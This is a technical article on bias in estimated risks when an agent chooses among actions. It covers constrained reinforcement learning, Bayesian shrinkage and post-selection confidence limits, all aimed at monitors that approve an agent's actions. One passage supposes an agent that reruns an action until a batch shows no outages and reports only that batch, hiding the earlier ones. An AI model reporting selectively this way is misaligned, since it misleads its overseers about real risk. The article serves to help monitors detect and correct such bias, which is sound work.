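In constrained reinforcement learning, a program maximises reward while keeping its expected total cost under a limit. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured the error in such programs' cost estimates in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*. At intervals during training, they ran the current policy for 1,000 episodes (complete attempts at the task), averaged the discounted costs, and subtracted this average from the program's estimate. Two standard methods consistently underestimated cost across the tested environments. When a program exceeds its limit, it changes its policy to reduce the estimated cost, which favours actions whose cost it has underestimated.

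Their correction, called MICE, adds an extra cost in states that resemble past trouble:

1. The program stores the unsafe states that its most recent policy visited, in compressed form.
2. For each new state, it finds the ten most similar states in this memory and computes an extra cost that rises with their similarity.
3. It multiplies the extra cost by a weight and adds the result to the cost in its update.
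4. It compares its estimates with the costs it actually incurred, then raises the weight if they were too low and lowers it if they were too high.

The last step is much like a check with fresh data, and it keeps the correction from growing without limit. The weight also shrinks over time. The proof that the estimates converge to the true cost relies on the extra cost going to zero.

Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks with hazards or boundaries and four running tasks with a speed limit, using six random seeds and 10 million training steps. The gap between estimated and true cost moved close to zero. The program's average cost stayed under the limit throughout training on the running tasks, and violations fell substantially on the navigation tasks. The paper plots average costs over time but gives no violation rates, so the improvement is hard to quantify. Rewards were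 mostly similar to or higher than those of the other methods. In a few tasks a standard method earned more, but only while exceeding the cost limit.

When the researchers replaced the memory-based cost with a constant, the program earned less reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. Raising every estimate equally is therefore less effective than raising estimates where the danger lies. On two navigation tasks, using the larger of two learned cost estimates reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it. The researchers attribute this to the correlation between the two networks, though the table above suggests that some underestimation would remain even if the networks were independent.

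MICE can only recognise danger that resembles something in its memory. In these tasks, which had a cost limit of 25 per episode, the program often ran into unsafe states, but an agent that has never seen an outage would have nothing to store. Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing records where unsafe experience is too expensive to collect, as in driving.

### Estimates that are too high on purpose

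Another approach is to make the estimates pessimistic from the start. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained a network to overestimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, such as a walking robot falling over. The training raises the estimates for actions the current policy would take and lowers them for actions already in the data, so unfamiliar actions look more dangerous. Before each step, the program draws up to 100 actions from its policy and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, even if that risk is above the safety threshold.

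If the 100 candidate actions were equally risky and their estimation errors were independent and normally distributed, the lowest estimate would be too low by an average of 2.5 standard deviations of the error. The built-in overestimate would have to be larger than that to keep the chosen action's estimate above its true risk on average. Actions drawn from one policy are often similar, so their errors are probably correlated and the real bias is likely smaller.

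In simulated robot tasks, the method cut failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods and earned similar or better rewards. It also reached a low failure rate earlier in training than a version that used an ensemble, a group of networks trained for the same job. Stricter limits slowed learning. Some failures occurred even with the limit set to zero, mainly because the network's estimates were poor early in training.

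Ensembles offer a different kind of pessimism. Wu and colleagues train several cost networks on the same data from different starting weights, and use

upper limit = mean of the estimates + k × their standard deviation

The estimate rises most where the networks' predictions differ most, which is usually where data are scarce. In tests against the average cost of 100 episodes, the ordinary estimate was far too low, while the raised estimate stayed above the true cost. However, the program has fewer policies to choose from, because it rejects some that are safe but uncertain. Wu and colleagues therefore stabilise the training, so that the networks' predictions converge near a good policy and the limit moves closer to the true value.

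*Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for programs that learn only from existing records. The upper limit determines whether the program works on increasing reward, reducing cost or both. The table compares the paper's results on four simulated running tasks with those of plain imitation of the records and of CPQ, an earlier method that assigns high costs to unfamiliar actions. The first number is the reward, where 1 matches the best episode in the records. The number in brackets is the cost, which is within the limit if it is below 1.

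| Simulated robot | Imitation | CPQ | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.99 (4.36) | −1.01 (0.00) | 0.88 (0.89) |
| HalfCheetah | 0.98 (19.04) | 0.71 (14.70) | 0.86 (0.00) |
| Hopper | 0.76 (12.14) | 0.57 (0.00) | 0.68 (0.79) |
| Walker2D | 0.78 (5.38) | 0.08 (0.96) | 0.74 (0.30) |

The ensemble method earned 5% to 12% less reward than imitation, and was the only one of the three to stay within the limit on every task. CPQ lost nearly all the reward on two tasks and still far exceeded the limit on a third, so pessimism about unfamiliar actions can reduce reward without ensuring safety. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ensemble, because the method also keeps the program close to the behaviour in the records.

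Other recent methods use simpler rules. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) trains its cost estimates for unsafe and unfamiliar actions to stay above a set floor on average. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the highest of four cost estimates and describes this as a heuristic.

### A cautious score is not a probability

None of these pessimistic estimates is a calibrated probability of harm. The network in Bharadhwaj and colleagues comes closest in form because it estimates the probability of failure, but its training inflates that estimate by an amount that depends on a weight in the training objective. When it estimates a 3% risk, failures should follow less than 3% of the time, but a monitor can't tell how much less from the estimate alone.

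An ensemble's upper limit depends on k, which the developer sets. Wu and colleagues use 2 in one experiment and 0.5 in another. Even if the networks' disagreement matched the true noise exactly, the limit would be less reliable for an action the agent has chosen. With normal errors and k at 2, the limit for a single action falls below the true risk 2.3% of the time. If the agent picks the action with the lowest limit from ten equally risky ones, that limit is too low 21% of the time. In practice the disagreement varies too, and the agent will tend to pick actions on which the networks happen to agree. Networks trained on the same data can also all underestimate the same danger, which keeps both their disagreement and the limit low.

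*CARE-VI* (2026) addresses selection bias in reward estimates by setting an error margin for each candidate before ranking them, so that all the margins hold at once with high probability. The method requires the margins to be calibrated. For harm, a monitor can calibrate a conservative risk score by recording how often harm follows each score level. The monitor should use fresh runs of actions the agent chose, because an action picked at random would have a lower risk at the same score.

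## Adjusting the estimate with prior knowledge of similar actions

When fresh runs would take too long or aren't available, the agent can still correct its estimate if it knows how risky similar actions usually are. If most actions of a certain kind have a risk near 2%, an estimate of 0% from 100 runs is probably partly due to luck, and the agent should report a figure between 0% and 2%.

Suppose the true risks of similar actions are normally distributed around a group mean, and each raw estimate is the true risk plus independent, normally distributed noise. The best estimate of an action's risk is then a weighted average:

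adjusted estimate = w × raw estimate + (1 − w) × group mean

w = variance of the true risks / (variance of the true risks + noise variance)

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it moves each estimate toward the group mean. Noisier estimates move further. In the earlier example of ten candidates, the noise and the true risks both have a spread of 1, so w is one half. The lowest raw estimate is on average 2.18 below the group mean, so the adjusted estimate is on average 1.09 below it, as is the chosen action's true risk.

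Smith and Winkler proposed a general version of this adjustment as the remedy for the optimizer's curse and called it "disciplined skepticism". Before seeing any estimates, the decision-maker starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the true values. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the estimates to give a posterior distribution, whose average is the posterior mean. The decision-maker then ranks the options by their posterior means and reports the posterior mean of the one it picks. In the normal model, the posterior mean is the adjusted estimate above.

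### Why the choice adds no bias

If the prior is correct, posterior means have no selection bias on average, whatever the selection rule. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* gives a short proof. Let D be all the data the agent has, m(a) the posterior mean risk of action a given D, and c the action the agent picks using D.

1. Once D is known, c is a fixed action.
2. Given D, the true risk of any fixed action a averages m(a), because that is what a posterior mean is. So r(c) averages m(c).
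3. The average of r(c) − m(c) is therefore zero for every possible D, and also zero over all of them.

The proof doesn't depend on the number of candidates, so it holds whether the agent searches through ten actions or a million. The earlier proof of the bias held the true risks fixed and averaged only over the noise. This one also averages over the true risks, and it assumes that they follow the agent's prior.

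### Ten actions with different risks

Suppose the ten actions in the running example no longer share a risk of 2%. Each has its own true risk, drawn from a Beta(2, 98) distribution, which has a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. A Beta(a, b) prior acts like an earlier record of a outages in a + b runs. After x outages in n new runs, the posterior mean is

(a + x) / (a + b + n)

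An action with no outages in 100 runs therefore has a posterior mean of 2/200, or 1%. An agent that wrongly starts from Beta(0.5, 99.5), which has a mean of 0.5%, would report 0.5/200, or 0.25%.

The table compares four ways of turning the same counts into a reported risk. In each case the agent picks the action with the fewest outages. The true risk averages 2% for an action picked at random and 1.03% for the chosen one.

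| Starting assumption | Report after no outages | Average report for a random action | Average report for the chosen action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw share of outages) | 0% | 2.00% | 0.06% |
| Beta(2, 98), correct | 1.00% | 2.00% | 1.03% |
| Beta(0.5, 99.5), mean too low | 0.25% | 1.25% | 0.28% |
| Beta(0.2, 9.8), spread too wide | 0.18% | 2.00% | 0.24% |

The prior in the last row has the right mean, but its standard deviation is three times too large. An agent using it would look accurate when tested on random actions, yet would report less than a quarter of the risk of the actions it chose.

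A wrong prior can be worse than none. With an approval threshold of 1%, the monitor would approve the chosen action 94% of the time using the raw figures and 99.9% of the time using the Beta(0.5, 99.5) prior, which gives even an action with one outage an estimated risk of 0.75%. Using the correct posterior means, it would never approve the action, because 100 runs cannot bring them below 1%.

### Whether a Bayesian has to correct for selection

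Statisticians disagree about how much the proof settles. In 1994 Philip Dawid pointed out that Bayesian conclusions already take all the data into account. García Rasines, in *Selective Inference*, quotes him as writing that "the posterior distribution of any quantity is the same" whether someone chose the quantity in advance or after seeing the data. A Bayesian therefore does not need to correct for selection. Dawid found this troubling because Bayesian answers often match uncorrected classical ones, which statisticians agree are biased after selection.

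Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*, uses a simulation to illustrate the argument that selection does not bias estimates already adjusted with prior knowledge. He drew sets of ten true values with a variance of 1 and measured each with a noise variance of 4. From 500 sets he took one value at random, and from another 500 he took the one with the highest measurement. In theory, the true value should rise by an average of 0.2 for each unit of the measurement. The slopes were 0.19 for the random values and 0.20 for those with the highest measurements. The values selected for being highest had higher measurements, but a given measurement implied about the same true value, on average, under either method of selection.

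*Dawid's Selection Paradox* (Senn, 2013) explains why the other nine measurements don't matter here. Having a fully specified prior is like having already seen thousands of similar treatments, each measured with an enormous sample, so nine more noisy measurements add almost nothing.

Critics object that few people have such knowledge. Someone who knows little about the true values usually picks a very wide prior to avoid influencing the result. But with a wide prior, w is close to 1, so the posterior means are nearly the same as the raw estimates and just as biased after selection. The proof still holds, because if the true values were that spread out, the best option would nearly always stand out and there would be little selection bias to correct. A wide prior is therefore a strong claim that selection hardly matters. Senn (2012), in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, writes that priors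 that give little information about a parameter are "infinitely informative about themselves".

Dawid agrees that this is the weak point. In a comment under Senn's 2013 article, he wrote that selection can leave the sensitivity of the conclusions to the prior "enormously inflated". The last row of the table is an example, since the wrong spread does no harm on average until the agent chooses an action.

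### When the other candidates matter

The usual prior also treats the candidates' true values as independent. Senn answers the paradox with a hierarchical prior, in which the candidates belong to a group whose mean is uncertain. The results for the other candidates then help estimate that mean.

Suppose all ten actions have the same true risk, as in the original running example, and the agent knows the risks are equal but doesn't know their value. It starts with a Beta(2, 98) prior for the shared risk and sees 20 outages in the 1,000 runs. The posterior mean for every action, including the one with no outages, is (2 + 20)/1,100, or 2%. If the agent had treated the risks as independent, it would have reported 1% for the action with no outages.

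A monitor that sees only the chosen action's count can't make this calculation. Given that the action had no outages and was the best of ten with the same risk, the correct posterior mean is 1.4%, but a monitor with no information about the other nine will calculate 1%. So even a Bayesian monitor needs information about the selection if the report leaves out the other results.

With the hierarchical prior, the estimate also depends on how similar the candidates are to each other. Senn gives an example in which the best drug in a class measures 3 and the others average 1, in units of the prior's standard deviation, with a noise variance of one half. If the drugs' true values are independent, the posterior mean for the best drug is 2, however many drugs there are. If all drugs in a class are equally effective, the posterior mean is 1.3 for a class of five and 1.0 for a class of 100. If three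 quarters of the true variance lies within classes, it is 2.2 for a class of 100, higher than with independent values. Data from a single class don't show how much classes differ from each other, so the researcher has to assume a value.

### Repeating a test until it passes

García Rasines also presents Yekutieli's argument that Dawid's conclusion holds for one kind of selection but not another. In the first kind, each candidate has its own true value, and the selection picks a candidate together with its data, so no correction is needed. In the second, the true value stays the same while someone draws new data until the result passes, so the posterior must account for how likely each possible true value was to produce a passing result.

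*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from online experiments. A company that tests many changes and launches the successful ones needs no extra correction if its prior is right, but a company that tests one change several times and estimates its effect only from the tests that passed does need one.

An agent could do the same with its simulator. Suppose it reruns one action in batches of 100 until a batch has no outages, and reports only that batch. With a Beta(2, 98) prior, a monitor that assumes this was the only batch gets a posterior mean of 1%. But every action would eventually produce a clean batch, so the report contains no information about the risk, and the right figure is still the prior mean of 2%. The number of earlier batches would be informative, but the agent didn't report it.

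Dawid is right that a correct prior is enough when the agent chooses among different actions. But as the critics point out, the guarantee depends on the quality of the prior, and a vague prior doesn't provide it. A monitor should therefore check where the agent's prior came from and whether it was tested on actions the agent had chosen.

### Learning the prior from past actions

Ben-Haim asks the same question about Smith and Winkler's remedy: "where do you get these pdf's?" (A pdf is a probability density function, such as the prior.) *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* goes further, arguing that Bayesian remedies are often unrealistic and that expressing all uncertainty as precise probabilities is a mistake.

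Ben-Haim's alternative needs no prior. For risks, the agent would set a limit and choose the action whose estimate could be too low by the largest multiple of its margin of error before the true risk exceeded that limit. With a limit of 4%, it would choose an action with an estimate of 2% and a margin of 1 point over one with an estimate of 1% and a margin of 2 points. This rule doesn't correct the reported risk, and it still favours actions whose estimates happen to be too low.

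Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior from data. The simplest version estimates the group mean and the variance of the true risks from the candidate set. Suppose ten actions cause 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4 outages in 100 runs each. The variance of these counts is 1.33, less than the 1.96 that noise alone would produce, so the estimated variance of the true risks is zero and every action gets an adjusted estimate of 2%, the group average. If the counts are 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5, their variance is 2.67. The estimated variance of the true risks is then 0.71, w is 0.27, and an action with no outages gets an adjusted estimate of 1.5%. Both sets of counts could easily come from ten actions with a true risk of 2%. The correction is weaker in the second case, where luck has spread the estimates out, so some selection bias is likely to remain.

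With a long log of past estimates, the agent doesn't need to assume that the prior is normal. Tweedie's formula gives the posterior mean directly from the distribution of the estimates. If f(z) is the density of past estimates at the value z, and the noise is normal with variance σ², then

adjusted estimate = z + σ² × slope of ln f at z

The proof takes three steps.

1. f(z) is an average of normal curves, each centred on a possible true risk r.
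2. The slope of one such curve at z is its height times (r − z)/σ². Averaging over r gives a slope for f of f(z) × (m − z)/σ², where m is the posterior mean at z.
3. Dividing by f(z) gives the slope of ln f, and solving for m gives the formula.

At the low end of the distribution, estimates become more common as z rises, so the slope is positive and the formula raises the estimate. If f is normal, the formula reduces to the shrinkage formula.

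*Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (Efron, 2011) examines how well this correction works on the most extreme of many estimates. The agent sorts its past estimates into narrow bins, counts them, fits a smooth curve to the logarithm of the counts and uses the slope of that curve. In one of Efron's examples, the true values follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, which has a long upper tail, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of 6 should then be lowered to 5, but shrinkage with a normal prior of the same mean and variance would lower it to 3.5. Efron drew 1,000 such estimates 100 times and corrected the 20 largest and 20 smallest each time. After correction, the errors were centred much closer to zero.

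Geneticists use the formula for the same reason, since a genome-wide scan produces very many estimates. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* contrasts it with methods that correct each variant's estimate without using the others.

Outage counts near zero are far from normal, but a similar formula exists for rare events. After no outages in n runs, the posterior mean risk is approximately

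(1/n) × (number of past actions with exactly one outage) / (number with none)

If the true risks follow Beta(2, 98), a log of 1,000 actions with 100 runs each will contain about 246 actions with no outages and 250 with one. The formula gives 1.02%, close to the exact 1%, and the agent doesn't have to specify a prior. Chance variation in the two counts makes this estimate uncertain by about 0.09 percentage points, and with only ten past actions the estimate would be useless.

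The log has to contain the estimates for every candidate. If it lists only the chosen actions, low estimates will be too common and the fitted curve will have the wrong slope.

### Actions unlike the others

All these methods assume that past actions resemble the new one. Efron calls this the question of relevance. An agent whose log consists of routine configuration changes might correctly learn a prior of Beta(0.5, 99.5) for them. If it applied that prior to major updates whose risks follow Beta(2, 98), it would report 0.28% on average for actions with a true risk of 1.03%.

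Shrinkage can also go wrong for a single unusual action in an otherwise suitable group. Hoff and Tokdar (2025), in *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups*, note that the average error across groups is close to zero while the error for any particular group is not. With the Beta(2, 98) prior, an action whose true risk is 10% gets an average estimate of 6%. An agent that picks the lowest risk would rarely choose that action, but an agent that cares mainly about benefit might. Tweedie's formula has a further problem at the extremes, where the slope of the curve is hard to determine because there are few past estimates.

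Mudd and colleagues, at Meta, designed hybrid shrinkage to reduce this problem. Ordinary shrinkage uses the same prior variance τ for every experiment. Their method replaces it with

(distance² + τ) / 4

where the distance is how far the raw estimate lies from the prior mean. A distant estimate gets a wider prior and so keeps more of its value. With τ and the noise variance both equal to 1, the two methods adjust estimates as follows.

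| Raw distance from the prior mean | Ordinary shrinkage | Hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 5.41 |

They tested it on 167 online experiments that Meta had later repeated with the same change and new participants. The average gap between the estimate and the repeat result, multiplied by 1,000, was 1.280 for the raw estimates, 1.121 for ordinary shrinkage (12% lower) and 1.012 for hybrid shrinkage (21% lower). The repeat results were also noisy, so the improvement relative to the true effects may be larger. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) also report, in a shorter paper of the same title, that 90% intervals had 92% coverage for the raw estimates and 91% for both kinds of shrinkage. Since the raw intervals were already reliable, selection had probably not distorted this set of experiments much.

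Their simulations covered stronger selection by keeping only the experiments with a statistically significant gain. Ordinary shrinkage was best when the prior was right, but worse than no correction when the true effects had very heavy tails. Hybrid shrinkage beat the raw estimates in every case with a wrong prior.

The hybrid method could be dangerous for risk reports because it adjusts extreme estimates only slightly. It assumes that the noise is normal, and so treats a very distant estimate as evidence of a real difference. But an agent that works with the logarithm of risk may have heavy-tailed errors. Suppose similar actions typically have a risk of 1%, the noise and true spread are each one power of ten, and the agent estimates a risk of one in a billion. Ordinary shrinkage would raise this to about one in 300,000, but the hybrid would raise it only to one in 300 million. If the estimate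 was the result of an error, the hybrid would leave most of that error in place.

### A better number or a better decision

Correcting the reported risk doesn't always change which action the agent picks. When all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinking them toward a common mean keeps them in the same order, so the agent's choice and regret stay the same.

When some estimates are noisier than others, shrinkage can improve the choice too. Suppose action A had no outages in 20 runs and action B had one in 200. The raw estimates are 0% and 0.5%, so the agent would pick A. With a Beta(2, 98) prior, the posterior means are 1.7% for A (2/120) and 1% for B (3/300), so it would pick B. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that, under a correct prior, ranking by posterior means is at least as good on average as ranking by raw estimates.

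*Valuing Winners* compared corrections on seven measures, including regret and the bias and typical size of the error for the selected option. Its simulations covered experiments with two to ten options, and one set imitated the mix of small and null effects on a commercial testing platform. On that set, cross-fitting had the least bias for the selected option, shrinkage had the lowest mean squared error, and choosing by the raw averages had the lowest regret. Bootstrap methods, which estimate the bias by redrawing from the data, had the same regret because they also choose by the raw averages. Cross-fitting might therefore suit a monitor that checks many reports and needs them to be right on average, while shrinkage might suit one that needs each report to be close to the truth.

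Even if the ranking of actions stays the same, a better estimate can change whether the chosen action goes ahead. In the Beta(2, 98) example, the agent chooses the same action whether it uses the raw or the correctly adjusted estimates, but a monitor with a 1% threshold would usually approve that action based on the raw estimate and never based on the adjusted one. A correction can also make this decision harder. *Valuing Winners* describes companies that replace an existing version of a product only if a new one is clearly better. Removing the bias can add so much noise to the estimate that the company can no longer tell whether the switch is worthwhile.

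## Upper limits on risk that hold after selection

A corrected estimate can be right on average but too low in a particular case. A monitor can guard against this by requesting an upper limit on the risk. A 95% upper limit comes from a method whose result is at or above the true risk at least 95% of the time.

Suppose an action causes no outages in 100 runs. Its ordinary 95% upper limit is the risk per run, r, at which 100 runs without an outage would have a probability of 5%. Solving (1 − r)^100 = 0.05 gives r = 2.95%. This limit is valid for an action that the agent chose before testing it.

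Now suppose all ten candidates have a true risk of 3%. Each has a 4.8% chance of causing no outages, so there is a 39% chance that at least one causes none. The agent then picks an action with no outages and reports a limit of 2.95%, which is below the true risk. The limit is therefore too low in 39% of cases instead of 5%. This problem doesn't occur in the running example, where the true risk is 2%, because the lowest limit the agent can report is 2.95%.

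Post-selection inference is the branch of statistics concerned with limits and tests whose error rates hold even when the data are used to choose what to estimate.

### Limits that hold for every candidate at once

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error budget equally among the K candidates.

1. The agent calculates a limit for every action with an error rate of 5%/K.
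2. It chooses an action by any rule it likes.
3. It reports the limit for that action.

For ten candidates, the agent solves (1 − r)^100 = 0.005, and the limit after no outages rises to 5.2%. Each of the ten limits has at most a 0.5% chance of being too low, so the chance that any of them is too low is at most 5%. If none is too low, the chosen action's limit isn't too low either, whichever action the agent chose. Zrnic and Fithian (2024) point out in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that this argument needs only a valid limit for each candidate taken separately. It holds regardless of how the errors are related or how the data influenced the choice.

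The table assumes that every action has 100 runs and that the chosen one caused no outages.

| Candidates | Chance that the ordinary limit is too low if every true risk is 3% | Bonferroni limit | Runs per action needed for a limit of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3.0% | 99 |
| 10 | 39% | 5.2% | 174 |
| 100 | 99% | 7.3% | 250 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 9.4% | 326 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 15.5% | 552 |

For K candidate actions and n runs without an outage, the limit is roughly ln(K/0.05)/n. It grows only with the logarithm of K, so searching a million actions instead of ten roughly triples it.

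Because all ten limits hold simultaneously, the monitor can also reject the agent's choice and approve a different action using the same limits. If the errors are strongly correlated and the agent knows their joint distribution, it can simulate that distribution to get lower limits than equal division gives.

### Spending less on distant candidates

Equal division gives an action that clearly lost as much of the error budget as a close rival. The zoom correction, introduced by Zrnic and Fithian, concentrates the budget on the close rivals. They describe it for the highest of several estimates, so the signs below are reversed for risk. For each possible set of true risks, the method does the following:

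1. It lets every estimate be off by a common radius r, or by half the gap between that action's true risk and the lowest true risk, whichever is larger.
2. It shrinks r until the chance that any estimate falls outside its range is 5%.
3. It keeps this set of true risks if all the actual estimates fall inside their ranges.

The upper limit is the chosen action's highest risk across all the sets the method keeps. A much riskier action gets such a wide range that it uses almost none of the budget.

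In practice the agent can solve a single equation. Let S(x) be the chance that an estimate is off by more than x in either direction, and D_j the distance from the chosen action's estimate up to action j's. The limit then lies r above the chosen estimate, where

sum over all candidates of S( max{ r, (D_j − r)/3 } ) = 0.05

The sum includes the chosen action itself, with D = 0. The basic method needs a known bound on the size of the errors, but the errors need not be independent or normal.

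Suppose ten estimates have normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The zoom correction limits errors in both directions, so it should be compared with other two-sided intervals. The upper end of a two-sided interval is 1.96 above the selected estimate with no correction and 2.81 above it with Bonferroni. If one other estimate is close to the selected one and the remaining eight are 20 standard deviations behind, the zoom correction puts the upper end 2.24 above the selected estimate.

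A monitor gets a tighter upper limit on risk than Bonferroni's only if some candidate lies more than four Bonferroni radii behind the chosen action, which is 11.2 standard deviations here. If every estimate had the running example's noise of 1.4 percentage points, that gap would be about 16 points, so there is no benefit when the ten actions are broadly similar.

The zoom correction works better on long lists with many weak candidates. Zrnic and Fithian tried it on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two language models gave the better answer. At a 90% confidence level, Bonferroni left nine models that could have the highest true win rate, and the zoom correction left six. On a second measure of strength, Bonferroni left two models and the zoom correction left one.

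### On average, or for this choice

The Bonferroni and zoom limits hold on average over all the choices the agent might have made, which statisticians call marginal coverage. Conditional coverage is stricter because it requires the limit to be right at least 95% of the time among the cases in which the agent chooses this particular action.

A limit can hold on average across an agent's decisions but usually fail when the agent picks a particular action. Suppose nine actions have a true risk of 1% and the tenth has a risk of 6%. The agent picks the tenth action only about once in 1,700 decisions, nearly always because it happened to cause no outages in 100 runs. The Bonferroni limit is then 5.2%, which is below the true risk. When the agent picks the tenth action, the limit is wrong 94% of the time, but the average guarantee still holds because the agent picks that action so rarely.

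*Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains which guarantee suits which question. A question about the effect of drug A, given that drug A won the trial, requires conditional coverage. Marginal coverage may be enough for a question about whichever drug wins. Similarly, a monitor can rely on a marginal guarantee to assess how often its agent's limits will be wrong over many decisions, but it needs a conditional guarantee to judge a specific action.

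### Conditioning on the choice

A conditional limit accounts for the fact that the agent chose this action. The agent holds the other nine counts fixed, works out which counts for this action would have led it to make the same choice, and calculates the limit as if only those counts could occur.

Suppose the chosen action and another action both caused no outages, so the agent broke the tie at random. The agent would not have chosen this action if it had caused even one outage. Given that it was chosen, its count had to be zero, so the count provides no information about the risk and the conditional limit is 100%. If the runner-up caused one outage, the limit is 28%. It falls to 6.5% if the runner-up caused two outages and to 3.4% if it caused four. In the running example, two or more actions tie for the lowest count about six times in ten, and every such tie gives a limit of 100%.

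Estimates with normal errors have the same problem in a milder form. The chosen estimate then follows a normal distribution cut off at the runner-up's estimate, and an estimate just below the cut-off is compatible with a very high true risk. When the gap between the two estimates is small, the upper limit lies about 3σ²/gap above the chosen estimate, where σ is the standard deviation of the errors. Zrnic and Fithian cite a proof by Kivaranovic and Leeb that intervals computed this way have infinite average length.

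Conditional limits need almost no correction, though, when the winner is clearly ahead of the other candidates. In Zrnic and Fithian's test on climate records, the conditional intervals were the narrowest of all the methods for the warmest and coldest places on Earth, but very wide for the warmest and coldest days of the year.

The economists Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey designed a hybrid method that puts a ceiling on the conditional limit.

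1. It spends a small part of the error budget, such as 0.5 of the 5 percentage points, on simultaneous limits for all candidates.
2. It uses the rest on a conditional limit, which assumes both that the agent chose this action and that the action's simultaneous limit is right.

The result never exceeds the simultaneous limit from the first step. The table shows how far the 95% upper limit lies above the chosen estimate for ten candidates with independent normal errors. All figures are in standard deviations of one estimate. The one-sided Bonferroni limit is always 2.58 above the estimate, and the ordinary limit is always 1.64 above it.

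| Gap to the runner-up | Conditional limit | Hybrid limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 3.28 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 3.23 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.93 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.74 |

Both methods give a lower limit than Bonferroni only when the gap is more than about 1.3 standard deviations. If ten actions are equally risky, the gap averages 0.54 standard deviations, so Bonferroni will usually give the lowest limit of the three. The hybrid method also lacks the stricter guarantee. Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *Infer-and-widen, or not?* that it has only marginal coverage, since its first step may fail more often for some choices than for others.

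Perry and colleagues criticise methods like Bonferroni that widen an interval equally on both sides of a biased estimate. In one test, they added random noise to 100 equally good options before picking the highest. Even the narrowest symmetric interval with the required coverage was wider on average than an interval that accounted for the selection. The wasted width matters less for a monitor that needs only an upper limit on risk, because it is on the lower side.

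### Choosing with a known amount of chance

Conditional limits become so wide because the agent always chooses the action with the lowest estimated risk, however narrowly it beats the runner-up. Bakshi and colleagues replace this rule with a lottery in which actions with lower estimated risks are more likely to be chosen.

1. The agent gives each action a weight of exp(−estimate/(τ × spread)), where the spread is the standard deviation of the estimates across the candidates.
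2. It draws one action with probability proportional to these weights.
3. For every estimate the chosen action might have had, it calculates the chance that the lottery would still have picked that action.
4. It weights the normal error distribution by these chances and derives the limit from the result.

The lottery could also have picked the chosen action with a worse estimate, though less often, so the action's estimate remains informative even when another action's estimate is close. The setting τ controls how random the lottery is. If τ is q/ln K, the chosen action's estimate is on average at most q spreads worse than the best one. Bakshi and colleagues set q to 1, which for ten candidates makes an action ten times as likely to be picked as another whose estimate is one spread higher.

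In simulations that mostly involved picking the best three of 10 or 20 options, all four methods tested achieved the intended 95% marginal coverage.

| Method | Quality of the choice | Conditional coverage | Length of the intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised selection | Close to picking the best estimates | Yes | Shortest overall |
| Conditional limits without randomness | Picks the best estimates | Yes | 19% to 496% longer than randomised |
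| Choosing with half the data | Clearly worse | Yes | Similar or somewhat longer |
| Zoom correction | Picks the best estimates | No | Similar or longer |

One simulation included a decoy with no real effect but ten times the noise variance of most other options. When the decoy was among the winners by chance, the zoom intervals were wrong too often, while the other three methods kept their coverage. The quality column measures only the winners' estimated quality, so it doesn't directly show how much the lottery reduced their true quality.

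The published method has difficulty with rare outages. Its guarantee for yes-or-no outcomes is approximate, improves with more data, and requires probabilities that aren't close to 0 or 1. Its simulations used success rates of about 28% to 48%. The method also estimates noise from the observed rate, so an action with no observed outages would appear to have no noise.

An agent can avoid the normal approximation by applying the same idea directly to counts. Suppose it draws an action with probability proportional to e^(−outages), so each extra outage makes an action 2.7 times less likely to be chosen. If the chosen action has no outages and the other nine have 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4, the exact conditional limit is 6.9%, compared with 100% if the agent always picks the lowest count. The drawback is that an action drawn this way has 0.6 outages per 100 runs on average, instead of zero.

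### Choosing only among options that pass

Limits can also restrict which actions an agent may choose. Kim, Byun and Jang (2026), in *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference*, consider a ride-hailing company that pays drivers to serve certain zones of a city. The company wants as many extra trips as possible, but paying for one zone can draw drivers away from neighbouring zones. It therefore sets a guardrail, a maximum acceptable loss of trips in the zones where riders already wait longest.

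The method splits past data in two. It uses one half to generate 8 to 16 candidate plans and the other to calculate simultaneous limits on the harm each plan might do. A plan passes if its limit is within the guardrail. The company picks the passing plan with the largest estimated gain, or changes nothing if no passing plan has a positive estimated gain. An unsafe plan can pass only if its limit is wrong. If the chance that at least one limit is wrong is at most 5%, the chance of choosing an unsafe plan is also at most 5%, however the company chooses among the plans that pass.

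Past data rarely cover the exact conditions a plan would create, so the method uses data from similar conditions and adds a bound on the resulting bias to the limits. The table gives results for six months of simulated operation in which only the poorly served areas could lose trips. The demand figures came from real New York taxi records, but the effects of the payments were invented.

| Rule for passing a plan | Unsafe plans among those chosen | Share of runs with no change | Average gain in trips per half hour |
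|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated harm is acceptable | 755 of 4,722 (16%) | 2% | 307 |
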